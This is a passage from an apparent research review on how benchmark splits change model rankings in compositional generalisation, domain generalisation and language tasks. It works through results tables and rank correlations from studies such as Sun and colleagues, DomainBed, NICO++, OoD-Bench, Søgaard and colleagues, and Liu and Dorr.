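The grammar easily beats T5 on SCAN but loses on every split of the other two datasets, including those designed to test new combinations. T5 leads on all four GeoQuery splits, though by only 1.7 points on the length split. The ranking of these two systems therefore depends much more on the dataset than on the split.

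The hybrid does well because its grammar is usually right when it produces an answer. On GeoQuery's TMCD split, the grammar answered 43.7% of the questions and got 94.1% of those right. On SPIDER, the rules it learned couldn't represent the complicated syntax of database queries, so it answered almost nothing and the hybrid was effectively T5.

The 3-billion-parameter T5 beat the smaller one on all four SPIDER splits, including by 8.7 points on TMCD. On GeoQuery, it was slightly ahead on the standard split and 2 to 4 points behind on the other three. Those three splits each have only about 440 test questions, so gaps this small could be due to chance.

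Shaw and colleagues also tested T5 on a split that doesn't hold atoms fixed, SPIDER's template split. In it, 30.3% of the test questions contain an atom that never occurs in training. T5 got 53.9% of these right and 61.6% of the others. The TMCD split has no such questions, and T5 scored 60.9% on it, even though its compound divergence is more than twice as high (0.18 against 0.08). The extra divergence therefore seems to have made little difference.

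The TMCD constraint is also weak, since an atom needs to appear in only one training example to satisfy it. On GeoQuery's TMCD split, 53% of T5's errors involved an atom that occurred in only one training example. Part of the drop may therefore come from rare words rather than new combinations.

### Six approaches on eighteen splits

In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) tested whether different benchmarks of compositional generalisation rank the same methods alike. They trained six models: a one-way and a two-way LSTM, a Transformer without pretraining, the pretrained models T5 and BART, and Neural-BTG, which was designed for compositional tasks. They used SCAN, GeoQuery, SPIDER and COGS, a synthetic dataset for translating English sentences into logical formulas.

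Sun and colleagues used 18 splits, produced by eight strategies: random or standard splits, length, template, MCD, TMCD, two SCAN splits that restrict "jump" or "turn left" in training, and a specially generated COGS test with 21 kinds of new construction. They trained each approach at least three times per split.

The table shows average accuracy on each dataset's ordinary split (standard for GeoQuery, random for the rest) and on a harder test. The harder test is the special test for COGS, the average of three MCD splits for SCAN, and TMCD for the other two datasets.

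| Approach | COGS | COGS, harder | SCAN | SCAN, harder | GeoQuery | GeoQuery, harder | SPIDER | SPIDER, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 99.7 | 82.9 | 94.9 | 23.3 | 92.5 | 54.1 | 68.0 | 47.2 |
| BART | 99.7 | 78.6 | 99.1 | 1.1 | 89.2 | 48.2 | 32.7 | 31.2 |
| Transformer | 99.5 | 56.1 | 100.0 | 1.0 | 82.3 | 37.9 | 42.5 | 7.5 |
| One-way LSTM | 99.3 | 21.3 | 99.9 | 7.1 | 74.0 | 35.8 | 33.4 | 4.6 |
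| Two-way LSTM | 99.1 | 14.8 | 99.9 | 8.6 | 78.9 | 37.1 | 36.9 | 6.0 |
| Neural-BTG | 68.8 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 1.0 | 79.0 | 36.9 | 40.1 | 5.5 |

Kendall's tau between the ordinary and harder tests, newly calculated from these averages, is 0.97 for COGS, 0.87 for GeoQuery, 0.33 for SPIDER and −0.14 for SCAN. The COGS result is surprising because five of the six approaches scored within 0.6 points of one another on the ordinary test, and the order of such close scores usually changes between tests. On SCAN, three approaches scored about 1% on the harder splits, so the order among them is meaningless, but T5 rose from fifth to first with a wide lead.

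On SPIDER, most of the change in ranking comes from BART, which moved from last to second. Its accuracy barely fell, while the Transformer's dropped by 35 points. BART may have been making mistakes unrelated to new combinations. On GeoQuery, Sun and colleagues found that it added or dropped brackets on both ordinary and harder splits. If it did the same on SPIDER, its low score on the random split understates how well it had learned the task.

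Sun and colleagues computed tau for all 153 pairs of splits. The average was 0.22, far below the 0.76 they found between repeated training runs on the same split. Only ten pairs exceeded 0.7, and several of those paired an ordinary split with a compositional one. For example, the rankings on GeoQuery's standard split and SPIDER's TMCD split had a tau of 0.83.

They then asked what makes two rankings agree. Rankings on splits of the same dataset made with different strategies had an average tau of 0.38, compared with 0.32 for splits of different datasets made with the same strategy. They conclude that the source of the data predicts a ranking better than the idea of compositionality behind the split.

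However, the difference is small. In a ranking of six approaches, swapping one pair changes tau by 0.13. Eight of the 18 splits come from SCAN, and they make up 28 of the 41 pairs of splits that share a dataset, so the 0.38 mostly reflects SCAN.

The length splits support their conclusion more strongly. Splitting by length was the only compositional strategy they could apply to all four datasets, and they built the missing split for COGS themselves. Tau between these splits ranged from −0.09 to 0.54 and averaged 0.16, so four tests of the same ability produced largely unrelated rankings. Rankings agreed more when both datasets were written by humans. Tau averaged 0.54 between splits of the two human-written datasets, GeoQuery and SPIDER, but 0.19 between human-written and synthetic ones.

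Extreme scores don't seem to explain the low agreement in general, since Sun and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between the average accuracy on two splits and the tau between the rankings on them. But the 0.76 reflects only randomness in training. They used one random split per dataset, so their results don't show how much rankings would change between two random splits.

### Words the pretrained models already knew

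In COGS, the noun "hedgehog" appears in training only as the subject of a sentence, and the test uses it as an object. Pretrained models have an advantage here because their pretraining text probably contains many sentences with "hedgehog" as an object. To remove this advantage, Sun and colleagues replaced some of the words with invented ones, extending an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues.

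On the harder COGS test, T5 fell from 82.9 to 50.0% and BART from 78.6 to 44.5%, while the Transformer without pretraining went from 56.1 to 57.6% and ranked first. T5 and BART still scored 99.7% on the ordinary test with the invented words, so the words weren't hard in themselves. On SCAN's "turn left" split, T5 dropped from first to fifth.

The right ranking depends on the purpose. What a model learned in pretraining can count as a real advantage if it will be used for ordinary English, but testing whether an architecture can combine parts it has only just learned requires the invented words.

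### Newer models on the old splits

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two language models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on several of these splits. They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for whole answers that were correct. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, averaged over three runs.

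| Split | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, reinforced | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ, first MCD | 91.0 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 89.2 |
| CFQ, second MCD | 74.9 | 76.4 | 74.0 | 75.7 |
| CFQ, third MCD | 77.4 | 81.5 | 73.7 | 76.5 |
| SCAN, turn left | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, template | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
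| GeoQuery, length | 43.2 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 32.1 |

Most of the old gap on CFQ has closed, with fine-tuned models averaging about 80% on these three splits, up from 15 to 19% for the networks of 2019. The gap remains on SCAN's length split. The best result is 23.4%, from Llama with a more detailed reward, while the grammar-based parser of 2020 scored 100%. Specialised methods have reached near-perfect scores on SCAN and COGS for years, but *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that they need either extra generated data or drastic architecture changes that nobody has shown to work beyond such benchmarks.

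The order of the two models again depends on the dataset. After fine-tuning, Llama leads on all three CFQ splits and Qwen on both SCAN splits. On GeoQuery, Qwen leads by 23 points on one split and trails by 15 on the other. The order of the training methods is much more consistent, since reinforcement learning beats fine-tuning alone in every row for both models. However, reinforcement learning starts from the fine-tuned model, so this compares fine-tuning with fine-tuning plus further training.

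The gain also seems to come from choosing better among answers the model could already produce. When Fu and Liu gave Llama ten attempts at each question on SCAN's length split and counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct, the fine-tuned and reinforced versions both scored 23.8%.

Part of the improvement on CFQ since 2019 may not reflect better generalisation. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, point out that a pretrained model may already have seen the held-out combinations, which they call combination leakage. CFQ and SCAN have also been public for years, so pretraining data could include the test examples themselves. Repeating the tests with invented words would help to separate better generalisation from prior exposure.

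Xu and colleagues show a model all 16 examples of a rule that turns four-letter strings into four-by-four grids, with none held out, and ask for a program that reproduces the examples. The score, from 0 to 100, is high if the program is correct and treats each letter separately instead of listing whole examples. When each letter controlled one row, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7, the best of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. When each letter controlled a column, o3-mini scored 27.3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 led with 30.4. When each letter controlled four random cells, no model scored above 10. o3-mini's programs were almost always correct even then, but they hardly used the structure of the data.

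The latest evidence concerns length rather than MCD splits. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. They compared the bare model with several harnesses, which are programs that manage what the model reads. One harness, RLM, stores the text outside the model and lets the model pass pieces to fresh copies of itself. The bare model often did better than the harnesses on the short tasks, but RLM generally did best on the long ones, so choosing a system by its short-task results would often have meant choosing the wrong one for long tasks.

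## What happens to domain generalisation leaderboards when their data are divided differently?

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ERM did about as well on DomainBed as eight methods designed for unseen domains. They trained 45,900 networks in total. For each method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and splits. On four of the datasets, ERM beat the best earlier results they listed, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in four visual styles. They credit this partly to a larger network and stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes during training). The specialised methods might gain from these too, so the result doesn't refute the earlier papers.

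Since then, researchers have divided DomainBed's data and similar data in other ways, sorting test images by a score, holding out different domains, or grouping datasets by the type of shift. None of the studies below searched for the split with the largest distance between its two parts while keeping class counts fixed. Napoli and White did compute such splits for domain generalisation datasets, but they used them to choose models' settings rather than to test the models. The leaderboards therefore show how much rankings depend on how the data are divided, but provide only indirect evidence about maximally shifted splits.

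### Changing only the validation part

DomainBed's results include one such comparison, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings with three kinds of validation data. The table shows the average percentage accuracy on unseen domains over all seven datasets. IRM is invariant risk minimisation, and the MMD method trains features so that the MMD between domains is small.

| Method | Validation images from the training domains | Each training domain held out in turn | Validation images from the test domain |
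|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

No method beat ERM by more than a point in any column, but the ranking changed between columns. Of the nine methods, ERM ranked third, fourth and sixth across the three columns, while IRM ranked eighth, sixth and second. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider the last column a valid benchmark because it uses labelled images from the test domain.

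IRM ranks second only because of one dataset, Colored MNIST, which contains handwritten digits coloured red or green. The link between colour and label differs sharply between domains. When the validation images came from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% on this dataset and ERM scored 58.5%. IRM drops from second to last when only the other six datasets are averaged. A leaderboard average can therefore depend heavily on which kinds of shift its datasets contain.

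### Dividing test images by what pretraining had learned

By 2024, most leading methods started from CLIP, so their test scores partly reflected what CLIP had learned from captioned images. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) split the test images into those that CLIP had already matched to their labels and those it had not.

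For each image, they used CLIP to compute one vector for the image and another for a phrase naming its label, such as "a photo of a dog". The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so a higher score means a better match. They discarded images scoring below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels, and above 0.4, because these often contained the object's name in writing. They split the rest at 0.21, where the accuracy of a fine-tuned model started to climb steeply. They call this choice somewhat subjective and published the scores so that others can choose a different threshold.

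Every method was trained on the full training domains of five DomainBed datasets, and only the test images were divided. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, and its last column covers all test images, including the discarded ones.

| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| MIRO with SWAD | 83.6 | 55.3 | 77.0 |
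| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| VL2V-SD | 81.6 | 53.7 | 74.9 |
| MPA | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| Model also trained on the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

MIRO keeps the network's features close to the pretrained ones. MPA and SWAD average the network's weights over part of the training run. CLIPood averages the network's weights with those of the original CLIP and keeps the network's outputs close to CLIP's. VL2V-SD trains the image network to imitate a mixture of CLIP's image and text outputs.

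All 12 methods that Teterwak and colleagues tested lose between 24 and 30 points on the poorly aligned images, but their order barely changes. A new calculation from their averages gives a Spearman's rho of 0.94 between the rankings on the two parts. CLIPood and MIRO with MPA swap first place, but they are only 0.1 points apart on the poorly aligned images. That swap depends on one dataset, the wildlife photographs of TerraIncognita. Averaged over the other four datasets, CLIPood leads by 66.4% to 65.3%.

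The order is probably stable because the methods' scores are far apart. They span 14 points on the well-aligned images, whereas the nine methods in the original DomainBed study were within two points of one another. ERM is also no longer close to the best method. However, Teterwak and colleagues used the recommended settings for each method, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had searched for good ones. Fine-tuning with ERM left CLIP 6 points worse on the full test data than no fine-tuning, so better settings might well help.

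Some individual datasets show larger changes than the average does. Rho between the two parts is 0.98 for DomainNet, 0.97 for PACS and 0.93 for OfficeHome, all of which contain several visual styles. It falls to 0.69 for VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, and to 0.34 for TerraIncognita. On TerraIncognita, CLIPood drops from first to seventh, and the last-placed method, which trains the last layer before the rest of the network, rises to second. On VLCS, MIRO drops from joint fourth to tenth, and ERM rises from last to seventh.

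Some of this reordering may have nothing to do with pretraining, because Teterwak and colleagues didn't hold the class proportions fixed. The "person" class dominates the poorly aligned parts of PACS and VLCS, so a method that recognises people well has an advantage there. Class proportions also differ substantially between the two parts of TerraIncognita.

Wrong labels are a further problem. When Teterwak and colleagues checked samples of images with alignment scores between 0.15 and 0.20, they judged 23% of the labels wrong on TerraIncognita, 12% on OfficeHome, 3% on VLCS and none on PACS. But wrong labels can't be the main reason every method scored below 25% on TerraIncognita's poorly aligned images, because a model trained on images from the test locations classified 83.2% of those images correctly.

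That model also helps show how much of the general drop comes from hard images. It was trained on images from every domain, yet its average accuracy still fell by 15 points between the two parts, compared with 28 points for CLIPood. More than half of CLIPood's drop might therefore remain even if it had trained on images from the test domain.

Teterwak and colleagues also tried dividing the test images by their visual similarity to the nearest image in CLIP's pretraining data, which is closer to splitting by distance. This made much less difference. On PACS, accuracy was 97.2% for images with a close match and 95.6% for the rest. On VLCS, accuracy was 74.8% for images with a close match and higher, at 77.4%, for the rest.

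### Changing the pretraining and the test domains together

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) changed DomainBed's protocol in two ways so that less test information leaks into the comparison.

The usual networks were pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, which resemble some of the test domains. On OfficeHome, retraining only the last layer of such a network gave 67.9% and retraining every layer gave 65.5%, which suggests that the test score depended more on ImageNet than on the training domains. When Yu and colleagues instead used MoCo-v2, a network pretrained on the same kind of images without labels, retraining only the last layer gave 43.4% and retraining every layer gave 57.3%. They therefore recommend pretraining without labels.

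Yu and colleagues also tested each trained model on several domains at once. A team that secretly tunes its settings to a test domain should gain less when the same settings must suit several domains. To measure the possible gain, they compared the best test accuracy among all settings with the test accuracy of the settings chosen by validation. The difference was between 0.07 and 1.26 points with one test domain, and 35 to 79% smaller with three.

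They then rebuilt the leaderboard for ten methods on five datasets. On DomainNet and NICO++, which have six domains each, they held out two domains at a time. The other three datasets have only four domains each, so they still held out one. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with ranks in brackets. MoCo-v3 is a newer version of MoCo, used here with a different network architecture.

| Method | Old protocol | New, MoCo-v2 | New, MoCo-v3 |
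|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 (1) | 69.0 (1) | 73.8 (1) |
| CORAL | 70.9 (2) | 67.8 (3) | 71.9 (3) |
| Fishr | 70.2 (3) | 65.4 (8) | 71.8 (6) |
| SagNet | 70.2 (4) | 65.2 (9) | 71.2 (9) |
| Mixup | 69.6 (5) | 66.3 (4) | 71.9 (4) |
| ERM | 69.6 (6) | 65.7 (6) | 71.8 (5) |
| RSC | 69.0 (7) | 67.9 (2) | 72.0 (2) |
| Group DRO | 67.6 (8) | 64.9 (10) | 71.3 (8) |
| IRM | 67.5 (9) | 65.5 (7) | 71.6 (7) |
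| MMD | 65.8 (10) | 65.9 (5) | 67.0 (10) |

The largest changes in rank are five places. RSC, which hides the features a network relies on most so that the network has to learn others, rises from seventh to second. With MoCo-v2, MMD also rises five places, while Fishr and SagNet each fall five. Fishr makes the gradients of the loss vary by similar amounts in each domain, and SagNet discourages reliance on an image's style.

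Several of these changes in rank mean less than they appear to. RSC leads ERM by a clear 2.2 points with MoCo-v2, but by only 0.2 with MoCo-v3, where the methods ranked second to seventh are within 0.4 points of each other. MMD rose partly because Yu and colleagues changed the range of its settings, since its training loss otherwise didn't fall. Its old score on DomainNet was 23.4%, with a very large spread between runs.

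SagNet's fall is partly due to an error in the table. Its OfficeHome score with MoCo-v2 is 59.2% on the leaderboard but 61.2% in the detailed results, which matches the average of the four domain scores there. With the higher figure, SagNet would come seventh instead of ninth.

None of these leaderboards changes only the test domains, but the published scores can be used to partly separate the effect of the split from that of pretraining. On PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, the pretraining changed but the split did not. A new calculation for these three datasets, using SagNet's corrected score, gives a rho of 0.63 between the old ranking and the MoCo-v2 ranking. RSC still rises from eighth to second. On DomainNet and NICO++, where both the pretraining and the number of test domains changed, rho is 0.37. Without MMD, rho is 0.67 for the first three datasets and 0.48 for the other two.

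Pretraining alone can therefore reorder the leaderboard. Holding out more domains may have reordered it further, but the lower correlation could equally come from the datasets. Yu and colleagues also took most of the old scores from earlier work, which used more trials per method and sometimes shorter training on DomainNet.

They also trained the methods on DomainNet and NICO++ without any pretraining. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the MoCo-v2 leaderboard and 0.26 with the old one. SWAD, first on all three leaderboards above, still led on DomainNet. But on NICO++ it scored 3.5 points below Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains.

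### Holding out different domains with the pretraining fixed

The NICO++ dataset gives cleaner evidence about the choice of test domains. Its photographs show every class in the same ten settings, such as grass, water or dim light. Zhang and colleagues trained methods on six settings and tested them on the other four, with three different choices of test settings. They used the same network and ImageNet pretraining throughout. The table shows average percentage accuracy over the four test settings.

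| Method | Sand, winter, outdoor, dark | Autumn, winter, dark, dim | Rock, indoor, outdoor, dim |
|---|---|---|---|
| EoA | 79.5 | 80.7 | 74.2 |
| CORAL | 79.2 | 80.6 | 74.0 |
| JiGen | 79.2 | 79.6 | 73.1 |
| StableNet | 78.8 | 80.2 | 73.9 |
| MMD | 78.2 | 79.7 | 73.4 |
| Group DRO | 77.7 | 79.1 | 72.8 |
| ERM | 77.6 | 79.1 | 72.6 |
| SagNet | 77.1 | 78.5 | 71.9 |
| IRM | 68.4 | 70.3 | 61.8 |

EoA combines several models, each of which averages its weights during training. StableNet reweights the training examples to make features less dependent on one another. JiGen adds the task of solving jigsaw puzzles made from the images to the network's training.

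Zhang and colleagues note that EoA, CORAL and StableNet perform consistently well. The rankings of the 13 methods with results on all three choices are nearly identical, with a newly calculated rho of 0.95 to 0.98 between any two rankings. Without IRM, which comes last by a wide margin every time, the lowest rho is 0.93. SWAD, which has results on only two of the choices, led by 0.05 points on the first and came fourth on the second.

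The third choice was harder. ERM scored 5 points lower on it than on the first, mostly because it got only 58% of the indoor photographs right. The added difficulty made almost no difference to the ranking of methods, even though the leading ones are within about a point of one another.

Such small gaps recurred partly because results on NICO++ varied little between training runs. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.2 points for 14 of 16 methods, whereas on PACS it ranged from 0.4 to 3.0 points. The three choices also share some training and test settings, which makes their rankings more alike than those from three independent splits would be.

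Zhang and colleagues made a bigger change by giving each class its own training and test settings, and compared two versions. In the random version, a setting paired with one class in training can appear with another class in the test, so a model that has learned to associate grass with dogs may have to recognise a different animal on grass. In the compositional version, the settings that dominate the training images never appear in the test, so they cannot mislead the model in this way.

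| Method | Random | Compositional |
|---|---|---|
| StableNet | 77.4 | 78.2 |
| EoA | 76.2 | 79.6 |
| SWAD | 75.6 | 77.0 |
| JiGen | 75.4 | 78.8 |
| FACT | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| RSC | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| ERM | 74.2 | 78.0 |

Rho for the 11 methods tested on both versions is 0.66, well below the values for different choices of shared test settings. RSC beat ERM by 1.0 point on the random version and lost by 2.3 on the compositional one. With a smaller network, rho rose to 0.83, but RSC still beat ERM on the random version and lost on the compositional one. The ranking seems to depend more on whether a setting is merely unfamiliar or misleading than on which settings the test contains.

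### Unfamiliar features and misleading ones

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, give this distinction a mathematical form. They consider features that don't determine the label, such as the colour of an animal when the task is to tell cats from dogs. Diversity shift occurs when such a feature takes values in one part of the data that never appear in the other. Correlation shift occurs when the same values appear in both parts but go with different labels. If p and q are the distributions in the training and test parts, z is the value of the feature and y is the label, then for features with separate values

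diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over values of z found in only one part

correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z)q(z)) × Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, over values of z found in both parts

where the inner sum runs over the labels. Both measures range from 0 to 1. For continuous features, integrals replace the sums over z.

Suppose half the training animals are black and half white, while half the test animals are black and half ginger. White and ginger each occur in only one part, so the diversity shift is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If half the black animals in each part are cats, the correlation shift is 0. The earlier example had black cats and white dogs in training and the reverse in the test. Both colours occur in both parts, so the diversity shift is 0. Each colour contributes √(0.5 × 0.5) × 2 = 1 to the sum, so the correlation shift is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1, the highest possible value.

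The definitions assume that class proportions are the same in both parts, much as the class-count constraint requires. Nobody has a list of the relevant features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which part an image came from, given the image and its label, and use the features it learns. They found that the MMD and the Wasserstein distance barely changed with correlation shift in variants of Colored MNIST. An algorithm that maximises such a distance over all inputs may therefore produce mostly diversity shift. Dimitriadis and colleagues still used the distinction in 2026, and attributed correlation shift to a hidden variable that affects both a feature and the label. For example, where a photograph is taken can influence both which animal is in it and the background.

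Ye and colleagues measured the shift in existing datasets and found that most contain mainly one type. They then tested ERM and 15 other methods on four datasets dominated by diversity shift (PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and the tissue slides from different hospitals) and three dominated by correlation shift (Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO, the predecessor of NICO++). CelebA contains photographs of faces in which hair colour is linked to gender. A method gets +1 on a dataset if its accuracy is above the error bar for ERM, −1 if it is below, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the totals and, for the datasets with correlation shift, the accuracies in per cent. VREx penalises differences in error between the training domains.

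| Method | Diversity total | Correlation total | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 | 30.5 | 85.8 | 69.8 |
| ERM | 0 | 0 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
| Group DRO | −1 | +1 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 |
| IRM | −1 | 0 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 |

RSC, MMD and SagNet have positive totals only for diversity shift, while VREx and group DRO have them only for correlation shift. No method has a positive total for both. Across all 16 methods, the two sets of totals have a rho of about −0.1, so a method's total for one kind of shift is almost no help in predicting its total for the other.

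However, the totals make small differences look decisive. On PACS, ERM's error bar rounds to zero, so MMD got a full point for scoring 81.7% when ERM scored 81.5%. The points that put VREx and group DRO ahead of ERM on correlation shift both come from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset. Without it, no method has a positive total for correlation shift. On CelebA, the best methods beat ERM by only 0.3 percentage points. Ye and colleagues conclude that current methods are still largely vulnerable to misleading features in realistic images, and caution that the ranking score doesn't show that one method is definitely better than another.

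The two groups of datasets also differ in their validation data and networks, as well as in the type of shift. Ye and colleagues chose settings using validation images from the test domain for Colored MNIST and CelebA, but from the training domains for PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. Using images from the test domain probably helped some methods on Colored MNIST. In the DomainBed study, IRM beat ERM on that dataset by 12 points with validation images from the test domain, but scored about the same as ERM with images from the training domains. The network was a small two-layer one for Colored MNIST, a larger one without pretraining for NICO, and a pretrained one for the other datasets.

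Comparisons within one dataset avoid most of these problems. When Zhang and colleagues let settings mislead the model on NICO++, RSC did better relative to ERM. But its total was negative on Ye and colleagues' correlation-shift datasets, so knowing that a split contains mainly correlation shift isn't enough to predict which methods will do well.

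## Does a harder split predict how methods do on new data?

A harder split is a good basis for choosing a method only if the methods that do well on it also do well on new data. Testing this requires newly collected data, or at least data set aside before the re-splitting. In the language experiments below, harder splits often gave better estimates of a model's score on new data than random splits did, but they were no better at predicting which model would rank first.

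### Scores on new text

Gorman and Bedrick recommended random splits after re-splitting a tagging benchmark. Søgaard and colleagues replied by testing one model on each of seven language tasks, with up to five kinds of test set. Besides standard and random splits, they used a length-based split, which holds out the longest sentences, and their neighbour-based splits, which aim for a large Wasserstein distance. The fifth kind was a new sample of similar text, such as Xinhua news for a part-of-speech tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal, or tweets from a later day for emoji prediction.

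Most of the scores are error reductions:

r = (p − b)/(1 − b)

Here p is the model's performance and b is the performance of random guessing. If guessing is right 20% of the time and the model is right 60% of the time, r is 0.5. For headline writing, b is the score for copying the article's first sentence. For translation quality, the table gives the typical size of the model's error, so lower is better.

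| Task | Standard | Random | Length-based | Neighbour-based | New text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identifying a word in a sentence | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Translation quality (error) | 0.502 | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
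| Predicting emojis | – | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | – | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated the model's performance on new text in all seven tasks. Neighbour-based splits overestimated it in four, and they came closer than random splits to the new-text score in five. Søgaard and colleagues report a mean squared error, measured against the new-text scores, of 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length-based splits and 0.011 for neighbour-based splits.

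Most of this advantage comes from two tasks, identifying a word and detecting swapped words. Recalculating from the table without them gives 0.005 for random splits, 0.009 for length-based splits and 0.004 for neighbour-based splits. On the other five tasks, length-based splits, which hold out long sentences, were worse than random splits, and neighbour-based splits were only slightly better than random ones.

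On the five tasks that have a standard split, the mean squared error is 0.050 for standard splits and 0.042 for random splits. The paper gives the mean squared error for standard splits as 0.179, which would make them by far the worst, but that number matches the average absolute difference.

New text can differ from old text in ways that a computed split doesn't reproduce. Søgaard and colleagues trained one headline model on articles from 1994 to 1998 and another on articles from 1999 to 2003, then tested both on articles from 2004. The model trained on older articles scored 0.161 on ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in word pairs with the real headline, and the other scored 0.208. A baseline that copied the article's first sentence scored 0.110. One cause of the gap between the models was that "U.S." had gradually given way to "US". A split that maximises the distance between word counts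 might separate sport from politics instead of old articles from recent ones.

A small increase in measured difference can also come with a large increase in errors. A simple classifier could tell the tagger's development text from its standard test text with 64% accuracy and from the Xinhua text with 69%, so by this measure the Xinhua text was only slightly less familiar. Yet the tagger's error rate, as a percentage of the rate for random guessing, nearly doubled from 3.9% on the standard test to 7.3% on the Xinhua text.

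### Two taggers that swap places

Søgaard and colleagues compare two methods only once. Their tagger ends in a conditional random field (CRF), a layer that chooses the best sequence of labels for a whole sentence instead of each label separately. On random splits, the tagger scored 0.962 with this layer and 0.952 without it. On the Xinhua text, it did significantly better without the layer (0.930 against 0.927), so anyone relying on random splits would have chosen the lower-scoring version for this text.

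However, the paper gives no neighbour-based result for the simpler version, so the example shows that a random split can predict the wrong winner, but not that a harder split would have predicted the right one.

### The order of four models in 19 languages

Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, tested whether model rankings hold on new data. They compared a CRF, an LSTM, a Transformer and a much smaller Transformer on dividing words into meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". The word lists came from 19 languages, ten of them indigenous or endangered, and each had between 595 and 10,040 words.

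For each language, they set aside 10 to 50% of the words as new test data. They divided the remaining words into 90% for training and 10% for evaluation, either at random or by maximising the Wasserstein distance between the word parts in the two sets. They then checked whether the trained models ranked the same on the evaluation words as on the new words. They repeated this with many samples of new words, some drawn at random and others chosen to be as different as possible from the remaining words.

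Random splits predicted the order of methods on new words slightly better than maximally shifted splits did, even when the new words were chosen to be different. When the new words were a random sample, the order stayed the same in 91.47% of cases for random splits and 90.26% for maximally shifted ones. When the new words were chosen to be different, the figures were 78.67% and 75.79%.

The scores support a different conclusion. The table gives average F1 scores for the tests in which the new words were chosen to be different.

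| Model | Random split | New words | Maximally shifted split | New words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRF | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Small Transformer | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| LSTM | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Transformer | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

Random splits overestimated the score on new words by 0.15 on average, while maximally shifted splits overestimated it by 0.09. The harder splits therefore predicted the scores better, though they were slightly worse at predicting the ranking of methods.

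The difference in how well the order carried over is small, at 2.88 points. Each percentage appears to summarise 2,850 comparisons, so the difference amounts to about 80 of them. Many of these comparisons share a language and most of their words, and Liu and Dorr give no margin of error for the percentages. The safest reading is that the harder splits did not predict the order any better.

The rankings were also easy to preserve. The CRF led the next model by about 0.12 on average, and Liu and Dorr counted the two most common orders as the same because they differed only in the placement of two nearly tied models. Generalisation methods often score within a point or two of one another, and this experiment provides little evidence about whether such close rankings would hold. The "new" words also came from the same lists as the others, not from a new source or period.

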